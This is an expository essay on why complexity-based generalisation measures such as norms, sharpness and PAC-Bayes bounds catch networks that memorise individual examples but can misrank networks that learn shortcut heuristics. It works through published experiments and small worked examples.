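# Why generalisation measures that detect memorised examples can fail to rank models that have learned shortcuts

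## Memorised examples, memorised heuristics and the task of ranking models

A generalisation measure is a number that researchers compute from a trained neural network to predict how well the network will do on unseen data. Testing the network directly requires labelled data, and for many faults nobody has collected the data that would reveal them. Many generalisation measures rise when a network has memorised individual training examples. But a network can also fail because it has learned a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass they stand on. In some experiments, the same measures then rank good and bad networks no better than chance, or put them in the wrong order.

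### Old data, new data and other data

A classifier learns from a training set of labelled examples drawn from the training distribution P. Low error on the training set proves little, since the network may have memorised the labels, so practitioners also test it on held-out data from P. The generalisation gap is the error on fresh data from P minus the error on the training set. A network that makes no errors on the training set and misclassifies 8% of fresh examples has a gap of 8 percentage points.

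Once in use, the network may be given data from a different source, with a shifted distribution Q. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make a reasonably good guess about whether the patient had the disease.

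Their toy example is a set of images of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these images correctly: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Fresh images from P follow the same layout, so testing on them cannot distinguish the three rules. A simple fully connected network learned position, and when the experimenters moved the objects around, its accuracy fell to chance.

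Shape is the intended rule here, the one that designers want and that still works on Q. Position is a heuristic, or shortcut, because it predicts the label on P but isn't the rule that designers had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and nothing in the training images favours shape over position. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut more strictly, as a rule that agrees with the true rule on all the training data and has a shorter description. Real heuristics seldom agree with the true rule on every training example. Most photographs of cows show grass, but a few show a beach, and a network that relies on grass gets those few wrong. These examples are the heuristic's exceptions, and a network that fits them as well must have learned something besides the heuristic.

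### Scoring a ranking

Many generalisation measures are complexity measures, which score how complicated the learned solution is, for instance by the size of the network's weights. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) expect lower complexity to go with a smaller generalisation gap, and they do not let the measure use held-out data. A single value, such as 30, is uninformative on its own, so researchers train a batch of networks and compare their ranking by the measure with their ranking by how well they generalise.

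The usual score for the comparison is Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. If there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Here are four invented models, all with zero training error:

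| Model | Complexity measure | Generalisation gap on P | Error on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 points | 40% |
| B | 20 | 5 points | 10% |
| C | 30 | 4 points | 12% |
| D | 40 | 9 points | 15% |

Four models make six pairs. Against the gap on P, the measure misorders only B and C, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Against the error on Q, it misorders all three pairs that include A and orders the other three correctly, so τ is 0. The measure's values are the same in both comparisons, so how useful it seems depends on whether the researcher compares it with the gap on P or the error on Q. A network that has learned a heuristic could easily look like model A, with a simple solution, few errors on P and a great many on Q.

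A trivial measure can also achieve a respectable τ. Jiang and colleagues imagine one that ranks networks by their number of layers and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would have reached a τ of 0.362 on their models.

### The concentric circles

In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) use one small task to show two ways a network can fail to generalise. A two-layer network must classify points by which of two concentric circles they lie on. In the plain version, the network receives each point's position and can learn the circular boundary between the two groups.

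In one altered version, every point also carries an extra feature, a plus or a minus, that matches its label. The network no longer needs the boundary, because it can use the sign and ignore the position. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov say that the network memorises the mapping from feature to label, which they call heuristic memorisation.

In another version, the experimenters leave out the extra feature and shuffle the labels, so position and label are unrelated. With no rule to learn, the network can fit the training set only by fitting each point separately, which is example-level memorisation.

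Suppose that each of the two altered networks fits its training set and that the circles hold equally many points. The sign-reading network makes almost no mistakes on fresh points from P, since these carry the sign too, so its generalisation gap is close to zero. Its error rises to about 50% only on a distribution Q where the signs are random. The network with shuffled labels is already wrong half the time on fresh points from P, so its gap is about 50 points. A measure that predicted the gap perfectly would therefore give the network with shuffled labels a very poor score and the sign-reading network an excellent one.

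In their larger experiments, Bansal and colleagues varied each kind of memorisation with a parameter. The heuristic strength α controls how many training examples obey a planted heuristic. In Colored MNIST, a set of 50,000 images of handwritten digits, the heuristic is colour, with images of 0 to 4 in green and images of 5 to 9 in red. Label shuffling β is the fraction of training examples that receive random labels. Both parameters range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Five settings make ten pairs to rank, and a single pair in the wrong order lowers τ from 1 to 0.8. The validation sets for the planted heuristics do not contain the planted correlation, so the reported validation accuracy is accuracy on Q, although in most machine learning the phrase means accuracy on held-out data from P.

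### The claim and where it comes from

Bansal and colleagues mainly propose judging networks by how varied their neurons' activity is. In Appendix D.2, they compare their measures with three older ones based on the size of the weights: the 2-norm, the Frobenius norm and the path norm. They report that these norms do reasonably well at ranking models that memorise examples but "do poorly for heuristic memorization". The 2-norm, for instance, ranks film-review classifiers perfectly when the labels are shuffled but has a τ of 0 when the planted heuristic is a telltale adjective. Not all their results fit this pattern. They explain the poor performance on heuristics by saying that such measures are "conventionally based and tested on" the better-known kind of memorisation, in which a network stores individual training examples.

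This explanation was made after the fact, and Bansal and colleagues do not test it. Their experiments show that the norms rank some sets of models badly, but not why. Testing the explanation would require separating the history of the measures from other possible causes, for example by developing a weight-based measure on networks that have learned many heuristics and checking whether it ranks such networks well. If it still ranked them badly, the history of the measures would not explain the failure.

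A footnote elsewhere in the same paper suggests another cause. A function that encodes individual data points has to be much more complex than one that encodes a shortcut. The footnote is about neuron activity, but the same reasoning applies to norms. If shortcuts are simple, a complexity measure will give them a low score no matter which networks its inventors tested it on.

The historical part of the explanation is also too narrow. The appendix cites Jiang and colleagues for norm-based measures, but they did not shuffle labels. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on ordinary labels, varying settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and tested how well each measure predicted the gap on P. They also warned that training on random labels can give a misleading picture of a measure. A network whose heuristic holds throughout P has a small gap, so a measure does well in such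 a study by giving that network a good score. The history would be better described as "tested on the gap within one distribution" than as "tested on memorised examples".

### Whether a heuristic is something memorised

Bansal and colleagues group memorised examples and memorised heuristics together because both impede generalisation beyond the training distribution. That is a good reason for someone choosing a network to deploy to do the same. But calling both "memorisation" also suggests that a measure that detects memorisation should detect heuristics, and that it is incomplete if it misses them. Other definitions of memorisation give little support to that expectation.

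The use of "memorisation" varies even among researchers who have worked together. Belinkov also co-wrote *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which examines how four language models do arithmetic. The paper describes neurons that each respond to a numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more likely as answers, which helps the model with 226 − 68. The paper concludes that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" and rely on a "bag of heuristics", which treats heuristics and memorisation as different things. However, one of its section headings calls these neurons "memorized heuristics".

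A sharper criterion is to take an example away and see what changes. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, restate a definition from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, called counterfactual memorisation. For a training example x,

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x.

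If one green 3 is removed from the Colored MNIST training set, a network that relies on colour will still label that image correctly, because it can learn the same rule from thousands of other green images. The image's mem(x) is therefore about zero. For an image with a random label, mem(x) is large, because no other training image helps the network predict that label. By this standard, the network has memorised the randomly labelled image but not the colour rule.

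Training many models for every example takes a lot of compute, so Tiwari and colleagues propose a test for text that needs less. A language model may well complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", and the sentence may be in its training data, but the name is also likely after many other openings. They divide the probability of a continuation after its own opening by its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest models they examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that older criteria labelled as memorised failed this test. They count text that a model produces because it is common as generalisation, and a heuristic is a common pattern of this kind.

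The phrase "memorised spurious feature" also has a narrower use. Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, consider images whose background has no relation to the label anywhere in P. They show the trained model a training image's background without the object and test whether the output still correlates with that image's label. If it does, the model must have memorised that pairing of background and label, because the background carries no other information about the label. For two simplified models of neural networks, they prove that this kind of memorisation weakens as generalisation on P improves. There is no similar guarantee for a heuristic, because a feature that predicts the label on P can lower the error there, so a model that performs better on P may rely on the feature more.

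Memorisation can also be harmless. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes benign overfitting, in which a network stores the oddities of its training data but still follows the general pattern on any new example that does not closely resemble a stored one. Storing a rare case, such as the penguin among birds, can even help, because the network then does not have to change its general rule to fit it. The amount a network has memorised therefore does not reliably predict how badly it will do, even where no heuristic is involved.

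Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate memorisation from generalisation most explicitly, in *How much do language models memorize?*. They divide the information in a trained model into unintended memorisation, which is information about a specific dataset, and generalisation, which is information about the process that generated the data. They measure both in bits, by how much the model shortens a description of the data. When the data contain nothing to generalise from, everything the model holds is memorisation, so measuring it gives an estimate of the model's capacity. The conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, estimates this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

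Their definition treats the two kinds of digit experiment differently. With fully shuffled labels, each of the 50,000 training images has one of ten labels at random, and recording the labels takes about 3.3 bits each, or about 166,000 bits in total. Knowing the generating process does not reduce this number, so any labels the network has stored are unintended memorisation. In Colored MNIST at full heuristic strength, the rule that green means 0 to 4 takes only a few bits to record and holds for every further image from the same process, so it is information about the process. By this definition, heuristic memorisation is generalisation. The norms in appendix D.2 therefore indicate a simple network because the network learned a simple and correct fact about P, not because a second kind of memorisation went undetected.

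The verdict, however, depends on which process we assume generated the data. Nobody knows the true process behind natural data, so a reference model has to stand in for it. Suppose the reference is ordinary MNIST with colours assigned by coin toss. The match between colour and label is then a peculiarity of these 50,000 images, worth one bit per image, and the same network with the same weights now holds up to 50,000 bits of unintended memorisation. Choosing the reference means deciding whether the colours belong to the task. We cannot decide this from the training images, just as we could not tell from the stars and moons whether shape or position was the intended rule.

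## How complexity measures register memorised examples, and how they were tested

Researchers compute complexity measures from the trained weights and, for some measures, the training set. The weights reflect how hard the training set was to fit, and a set with shuffled labels is much harder to fit than one with correct labels. The main families of measure (norms, margins, sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds) all rely on that difference. Neither the weights nor the training set determines which features belong to the task.

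### How much a single example matters

Counterfactual memorisation compares performance on a training example with and without that example in the training set. Vitaly Feldman's leave-one-out score measures this as the probability that a network trained on the whole set gives example i its training label, even if that label is random, minus the same probability for a network trained without i.

The average score over a training set is the networks' accuracy on examples they trained on minus their accuracy on examples left out of training. The latter is what a test set estimates. If the examples are independent draws from P, the average score is therefore, in expectation, the generalisation gap (strictly, with the second accuracy taken from networks trained on one example fewer). A measure that predicts the gap thus predicts how much networks depend on the particular examples in their training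 sets.

Complexity measures look for the effects of that dependence in a single trained network, which is far cheaper than retraining without each example.

### Norms and margins

A simple example is a network with one input x and one hidden unit, which computes f(x) = v·max(0, ux) − 1 and chooses the class by the sign of f(x). It is trained on two points with opposite labels until its outputs are −1 and +1. The slope uv has to be 2 if the points lie at x = 0 and x = 1, but 20 if they lie at x = 0 and x = 0.1. Shuffling labels has much the same effect as moving the points together, because very similar images receive different labels. The output then has to change a lot over a short distance around thousands of training images.

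Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) describe the same idea in terms of capacity in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*. Each additional example with a random label requires new capacity because nothing the network has learned helps to predict that label, whereas a correctly labelled example mostly fits the function the network already computes.

The simplest way to look for this is the 2-norm of all the weights:

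‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …).

In the toy network, the smallest weights that give a slope of 2 are u = v = √2, with a norm of 2. For a slope of 20 they are u = v = √20, with a norm of about 6.3. Fitting shuffled labels requires a steeper function, which needs larger weights.

The Frobenius norm applies the same formula to the weight matrix W of a single layer:

‖W‖_F = √(sum of the squares of all entries of W).

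Researchers combine the layers' norms in different ways. The sum of the squared Frobenius norms is the squared 2-norm of the whole network, apart from any bias terms. Neyshabur and colleagues multiply the squared norms instead and call the result the ℓ2 norm. This product grows with shuffled labels because each layer can contribute to the steepness, and those contributions multiply. The "2-norm" of a single matrix, however, usually means its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen an input vector. The spectral norm also rises when layers must separate inputs that lie close together.

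All the same, two networks can compute the same function and have very different 2-norms. In the toy network, u = 200 and v = 0.1 also give a slope of 20, but the norm is now about 200. The path norm avoids this problem. A path runs from one input to one output through one unit in each layer, and

path norm = √(sum over all paths of (product of the weights along the path)²).

The toy network has one path, and its path norm is 20 for either choice of weights. In a larger network, shuffled labels should raise the path norm because steep changes require larger weight products along single paths, and because making many unrelated distinctions requires more paths with products well above zero.

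A further correction concerns the scale of the outputs. For an example x, the margin is

γ(x) = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class.

If we double the weights of the last layer, no prediction changes, but every margin doubles and the norms grow. Ordinary training does something similar by itself. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the scores grow, so once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training mainly enlarges its weights. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore divide by the margin. Leaving out constants, their ℓ2 measure is

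(‖W₁‖_F² × ‖W₂‖_F² × … × ‖W_d‖_F²) / γ²,

where d is the number of layers and γ is the 5th percentile of the training margins, so that a few extreme examples do not decide the result. Shuffled labels raise this ratio even if training somehow keeps the weights small. With a slope of 2 and points 0.1 apart, the toy network can put its outputs no further than 0.1 from zero on the correct sides, even with the best choice of constant. The weights are as small as before, but the margin is a tenth of its former size.

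### Sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds

Sharpness looks at what happens when someone disturbs the weights after training. If L̂ is the training loss,

sharpness = largest value of L̂(w + ν) − L̂(w) over all small changes ν.

Neyshabur and colleagues test a version in which each weight w_j may change by at most r(|w_j| + 1), with r = 0.0005. The argument for a link with memorisation is that a network that has stored thousands of unrelated labels has an intricate boundary between its classes, which runs close to many training examples. Almost any change in the weights puts some of those examples on the wrong side and raises the training loss. If the network relies on a shared rule, its boundary passes close to fewer examples, so the same change raises the loss less.

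That argument is weaker than the one for norms, because sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled. The toy network computes the same function, with slope 20, whether u = v = √20 or u = 200 and v = 0.1. Adding 0.05 to v raises the slope to about 20.2 in the first case and to 30 in the second.

PAC-Bayes bounds combine sharpness with a norm. They concern a network with random noise in its weights, here Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For m training examples, Neyshabur and colleagues give a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

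expected loss on fresh data ≤ training loss + expected sharpness + 4√[(‖w‖₂²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)) / m].

Expected sharpness is the average rise in training loss that the noise causes, rather than the worst possible rise. Whoever computes the bound chooses σ, and a larger σ shrinks the last term but increases the expected sharpness. A network trained on shuffled labels has larger weights and tolerates less noise before its training loss rises, and both worsen this trade-off. If the norm doubles and the tolerable σ halves, ‖w‖₂²/(2σ²) becomes sixteen times as large. The large benchmarks turn the bound into a single number by finding the largest σ that keeps the average training error at 10% or less, then using it to compute a version of the last term.

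This bound applies only to fresh data from P, because its proof assumes that training and future examples come from the same distribution. A small value therefore guarantees nothing about data from Q.

### Networks that fit random labels

Random labels became central to this field through an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced all the labels with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. They did not adjust the training settings. The networks below had no data augmentation or weight decay, two common techniques against overfitting:

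| Network | Correct labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

The difference between the two accuracies estimates the average leave-one-out score. For Inception it is about 0.14 with correct labels and 0.90 with random ones. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without tuning for the purpose.

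Zhang and colleagues also varied the fraction of random labels from 0 to 1, as Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov did with their label shuffling β. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every fraction, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing with ten classes. When half the labels are random, for example, a network can still use the regularity in the other half while memorising the randomly labelled examples.

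A network does not have to be unusually large to memorise its training examples. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples of d numbers each. They trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so about 102,000 weights would be enough, and the smallest network they tested had 1.2 million.

The experiment rules out any explanation of generalisation based only on the architecture. The network trained on correct labels and the one trained on random labels have the same number of weights, but the first has a gap of 14 points and the second a gap of 90. More refined measures of what an architecture can represent have the same problem. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how closely a class of functions can match random labels, and for these networks it is about as high as it can be. *Benign interpolation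 and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes more generally that deep networks do not have a simple model class, even counting only the functions that training reaches, because if they did, they would have failed to fit the random labels.

That leaves measures of the particular solution, which should at least give a worse score to the network trained on random labels. Meeting this requirement doesn't show that a measure can rank models trained on correct labels. Zhang and colleagues gave an example of a norm that fails to do so. They fitted handwritten digits with a linear method that finds the solution with the smallest 2-norm. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell by half.

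### Random labels as a test of the measures

Neyshabur and colleagues listed three things that a good complexity measure should explain. The first was that networks trained on real labels should have much lower complexity than networks trained on random ones. They trained VGG, a convolutional network, to zero training error on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with either correct or random labels. Four norms divided by the margin (the ℓ2 norm, two path norms and the spectral norm) were higher for random labels at every size. The difference widened as the training set grew, as expected if fitting each random label requires additional capacity.

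Sharpness alone was less reliable. Among larger networks, it was higher for those trained on random labels, but among smaller networks it was lower for them. Plotting expected sharpness against the norm term of the PAC-Bayes bound separated the two kinds of network, because those trained on random labels had larger norms at the same expected sharpness.

In a further experiment, all the networks had to fit the same 10,000 correctly labelled images, plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images whose size varied between networks. Larger confusion sets produced higher test error and higher norms, while sharpness was again a poor measure. Norms therefore passed a fairly direct test of whether a measure can rank networks by how much they have memorised.

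*Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) later introduced a version of sharpness that does not change when the weights are rescaled without altering the network's function, and tested it in the same way. Each network was trained to nearly 100% training accuracy on data in which the proportion of random labels ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Normalised sharpness tended to be larger in the networks that had fitted more random labels.

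Bansal and colleagues have good evidence for part of their historical claim. Researchers did test path norms and Frobenius norms on networks that had memorised random labels, and they treated success as a requirement for a measure. Shuffling labels does not produce pure memorisation, however, which slightly complicates the interpretation of these tests. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on randomly labelled images and then on fresh images, and found that the first round of training sometimes helped the second. It attributes this to the weights aligning with the main directions of variation in the images, which do not depend on the labels. A network trained on shuffled labels therefore also holds some general information about what images look like.

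As well as using random labels, Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer networks of increasing width on correctly labelled handwritten digits. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training set, and wider networks generalised better, so a good measure should have kept falling as width increased. The norm and margin measures fell up to 128 units, but the ℓ2 norm and one of the path norms then rose. The combination of sharpness and norm also stopped working at that width. The measures that had done well on random labels therefore did not explain why wider networks generalise better.

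### Two large benchmarks with correct labels

Jiang and colleagues' main experiment used 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Five repetitions and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training every network at the same cross-entropy, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

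"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" computed over 40 measures and reported Kendall's τ across all the models, along with a stricter score, Ψ. To get Ψ, it computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. A measure therefore can't get a high Ψ just by tracking one influential setting, such as depth.

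| Measure | τ over all models | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness bound (worst case) | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Depth alone (imagined measure) | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| 2-norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

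The 2-norm, which Neyshabur and colleagues had found useful in combination with sharpness on random labels, is almost useless here. Part of the reason is dropout, which switches off random units during training. More dropout usually reduces the gap, but in these networks it coincided with larger weights, and among networks that differed only in dropout, the 2-norm had a τ of −0.516. Much of the path norm's apparent success comes from depth. It orders networks of different depths almost perfectly, with a τ of 0.934, but its τ for learning rate is only 0.049.

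Sharpness did well here, the reverse of the result with random labels, where norms did well and raw sharpness did badly. The two tests used different versions of sharpness. Jiang and colleagues measured how large a disturbance the network can withstand, while the random-label test measured how much the loss rises under a fixed disturbance. Still, a measure's success on memorised examples was evidently a poor guide to its success on ordinary networks.

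An average such as Ψ can also hide systematic failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore looked at the worst case. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset (again CIFAR-10 or SVHN), with ten random seeds for each. An "environment" is a pair of combinations that differ in one setting, such as depth 2 and depth 3. Each environment has 100 pairs of trained networks, with one network from each combination. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that a measure ranks in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose errors clearly differ.

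Each of the 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested ordered every pair wrongly in at least one environment. This is a severe standard, because one bad environment is enough for a measure to fail, and some measures did well in a large majority of environments. But many measures failed in most of the environments where depth varied. Width was hard to judge, because only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after the researchers discarded those where the differences in error were too small to distinguish from noise.

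For some shallow, narrow networks, measures based on products of Frobenius norms rose as the training set grew, even though more data nearly always reduces the error. The measures divide by the number of examples, which should make them fall, but the norms grew too fast for the division to offset. Each additional example enlarged the weights, as the capacity argument predicts for a memorised example. Yet these examples had correct labels, and the networks trained on more of them made fewer mistakes.

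Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier, the support vector machine, to explain why a norm can be informative in one set of models and misleading in another. A provable bound on the classifier's error contains the norm of its learned weights, but the error does not depend on the norm, since multiplying all the weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. The norm results from the data and the training procedure, and it predicts the error only while that procedure stays the same.

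Neither benchmark shuffled any labels, but both, like the experiments with random labels, judged the measures by error on P. Error on P can have causes other than the kind of memorisation that Bansal and colleagues create with β. For example, a network that has stored no arbitrary labels can still misclassify an unusual breed of dog because it saw too few of them or learned a slightly inaccurate boundary. The leave-one-out score does not distinguish these causes, since its average equals the gap whatever produced it. Someone who defines memorisation by that score could therefore defend Bansal and colleagues' description of the history even for the clean benchmarks. On either definition, a measure could pass every test without having to rank two networks by their error on Q.

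### Failures on the training distribution

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, give reasons to doubt that the measures are reliable even in the settings where researchers developed them. They trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on 10,000 images of clothing from FashionMNIST, regrouped into two classes, and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the path norm rose as they corrupted more labels, as expected from theory. With a learning rate of 0.001, it started far higher, between 10,000 and 100,000, and fell as they corrupted more labels. They trained these networks using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, another common optimiser, a tenfold change in the learning rate also reversed the trend.

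A researcher who tested the path norm at only one of these learning rates would conclude either that it detects memorised labels or that it does the opposite, depending on the rate. The positive results of Neyshabur and colleagues come from a narrow range of training settings, so they are weaker evidence than they appeared.

The PAC-Bayes bound in the table above is among the better regarded measures, and it is less sensitive to such changes. At a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 with label corruption when networks were trained with Adam, but stayed between 12 and 13 when they were trained with gradient descent. In a collection containing both, the bound would rank every network trained with Adam above every one trained with gradient descent, however many random labels each had memorised. When Zhang and Louis held the architecture and settings fixed, the bound was also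 almost identical for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although networks make far more mistakes on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

One problem is that weights can grow without changing what the network computes. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. For networks whose function does not depend on that scale at all, Zhang and Louis prove that two training runs can produce the same function at every step even though one run's weights grow by a constant factor per step relative to the other's. The run with the growing weights needs an exponentially increasing learning rate and a matching weight decay schedule. If the factor is 1.0001, its weights are about 22,000 times larger than the other run's after 100,000 steps. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights will then have very different values for two networks that give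 the same output on every input.

Zhang and Louis consider the objection that a measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, because different optimisers can lead to different functions. They accept this, and say they object to a measure changing while the test error and the predictions stay essentially the same. Their numerical score for instability, however, matches runs by test error alone. It is the factor by which the measure typically differs between two runs whose test errors are close, for example within one percentage point. This standard is questionable for heuristics, because a network that uses colour and one that uses shape may have the same error on P, and a measure that distinguished them would count as unstable.

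As an alternative, they favour a bound that does not use the trained weights. It depends on the probability p that a network of the given architecture, with weights drawn at random, fits the whole training set. For a two-class problem with n examples, the error ε satisfies, with high probability,

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/p) + ln n + terms for the chosen confidence) / (n − 1).

Random labels make p much smaller, because very few random networks produce them, so the bound rises. In tests, the bound increased smoothly with label corruption and ranked the three datasets correctly. But it depends only on the architecture and the training set, so it cannot distinguish between two networks that share both, even if one training procedure produced a much better solution than the other.

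In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result for measures of trained networks. They return to using sharpness together with a norm, but compare networks on each separately. They expect a network that is lower on both to have the smaller generalisation gap, and make no prediction when the two measures disagree. Their score is the share of predictions that are wrong, so guessing would give about 50%.

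The results depended heavily on how far they disturbed the weights. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, 49.5% of the predictions were wrong when they paired the 2-norm with a sharpness measure for infinitesimally small changes, but only 3.4% were wrong when they used random noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. Replacing the 2-norm with a "function norm" made the results more dependable across different kinds of network. In a pool of models from four architectures, it reduced the error rate with the larger noise from 29.9% to 2.1%. To compute the function norm, they run the network on a fixed set of inputs, subtract the mean score for each input and take the Frobenius norm of the resulting table of scores. The function norm depends only on what the network computes, so rescaling the weights cannot alter it.

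These figures are not comparable with a τ, which counts every pair of models, including those on which sharpness and complexity disagree. They do suggest that some of the poor results in earlier benchmarks came from how researchers combined the two quantities and from disturbing the weights too little. Cheng and colleagues used the original labels throughout and predicted the gap between test and training loss. Even so, for a WideResNet without batch normalisation, all sixteen of their pairs of measures gave wrong predictions at least 27.7% of the time.

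## Why a learned heuristic can leave the measures unchanged or lower them

A heuristic does most of its harm on Q. For any network,

error on Q − training error = (error on P − training error) + (error on Q − error on P).

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, the only term that complexity measures address. The second is the shift term, the change in error from P to Q.

### How a heuristic moves error out of the gap

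Suppose that a network makes no training errors but follows a shortcut on fresh data. The shortcut gives the right label for a share p of examples from P and a share q of examples from Q. The gap is then 1 − p and the shift term is p − q, which add up to 1 − q. A more reliable shortcut on P makes the gap smaller, but the error on Q stays the same:

| Shortcut right on P | Shortcut right on Q | Gap | Shift term | Error on Q |
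|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 points | 80 points | 90% |
| 99% | 10% | 1 point | 89 points | 90% |
| 100% | 10% | 0 points | 90 points | 90% |

The shift term also depends on the choice of Q. For the network in the top row, it is 80 points if the shortcut holds for 10% of Q, zero if it holds for 90%, and −10 points if it always holds. The weights and training set are the same in all three cases, so a measure computed from them has the same value each time. Such a measure could at most rank networks correctly for one kind of Q, and to do so it would have to rise when a network relies on the heuristic.

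The shift term can be large on realistic data. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ordinary classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Accuracy was 88.8% on P but 32.2% on the group of images where the classifier did worst. If Q is that group alone, the shift term is 56.6 points. It is 41.9 points for CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's gender. For tissue slides from a hospital that did not supply training data, it is 16.9 points.

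On CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, the model with the lower error on P had the higher error on its worst group. The ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 90.6% on P and 53.3% on its worst group. Li and colleagues' alternative, which models the whole text and not just its label, had 79.8% and 61.4%. On Waterbirds, however, the alternative was better on both, so error on P and error on Q do not always rank models differently.

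### A hundred training examples

A small linear example shows what the measures do with such a network. There are 100 training examples with labels y = +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

- an intended feature, which always equals 0.125y
- a shortcut feature, which equals y in 90 examples and −y in the other ten
- a coordinate of its own, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others.

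The intended feature is perfectly reliable but small in magnitude, so a classifier needs a large weight to use it. The private coordinates represent the details that let a network recognise a single image. A new example has a new private coordinate that training has given no weight.

The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get its output, and predicts the sign of that output. Three simple solutions fit every training example with a margin (the label y times the output) of exactly 1.

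The shortcut solution gives the shortcut feature a weight of 1. That weight alone gives the 90 regular examples a margin of 1 and the 10 exceptions a margin of −1. Raising each exception's margin to 1 requires a weight of 2 or −2 on its private coordinate, so the squared norm is 1 + 10 × 2² = 41. The intended rule needs a single weight of 8, since 8 × 0.125 = 1, and has a squared norm of 64. Pure memorisation gives each of the 100 private coordinates a weight of 1 or −1, for a squared norm of 100.

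On fresh data, the shortcut solution is right whenever the shortcut holds, the intended rule is always right, and the pure memoriser outputs zero and has to guess. Let the shortcut hold for 90% of P and 10% of Q:

| Solution | Squared norm | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on Q | Gap | Shift term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut plus ten memorised exceptions | 41 | 90% | 10% | 10 points | 80 points |
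| Intended rule | 64 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Pure memorisation | 100 | 50% | 50% | 50 points | 0 points |

The norm correctly ranks the intended rule ahead of pure memorisation, which is the comparison that tests with random labels make, but it ranks the shortcut ahead of both. Kendall's τ between the norm and the gap is 1/3, because the norm misorders only the shortcut and the intended rule. τ between the norm and the error on Q is −1/3, because the norm also ranks the shortcut ahead of the pure memoriser, which has a lower error on Q.

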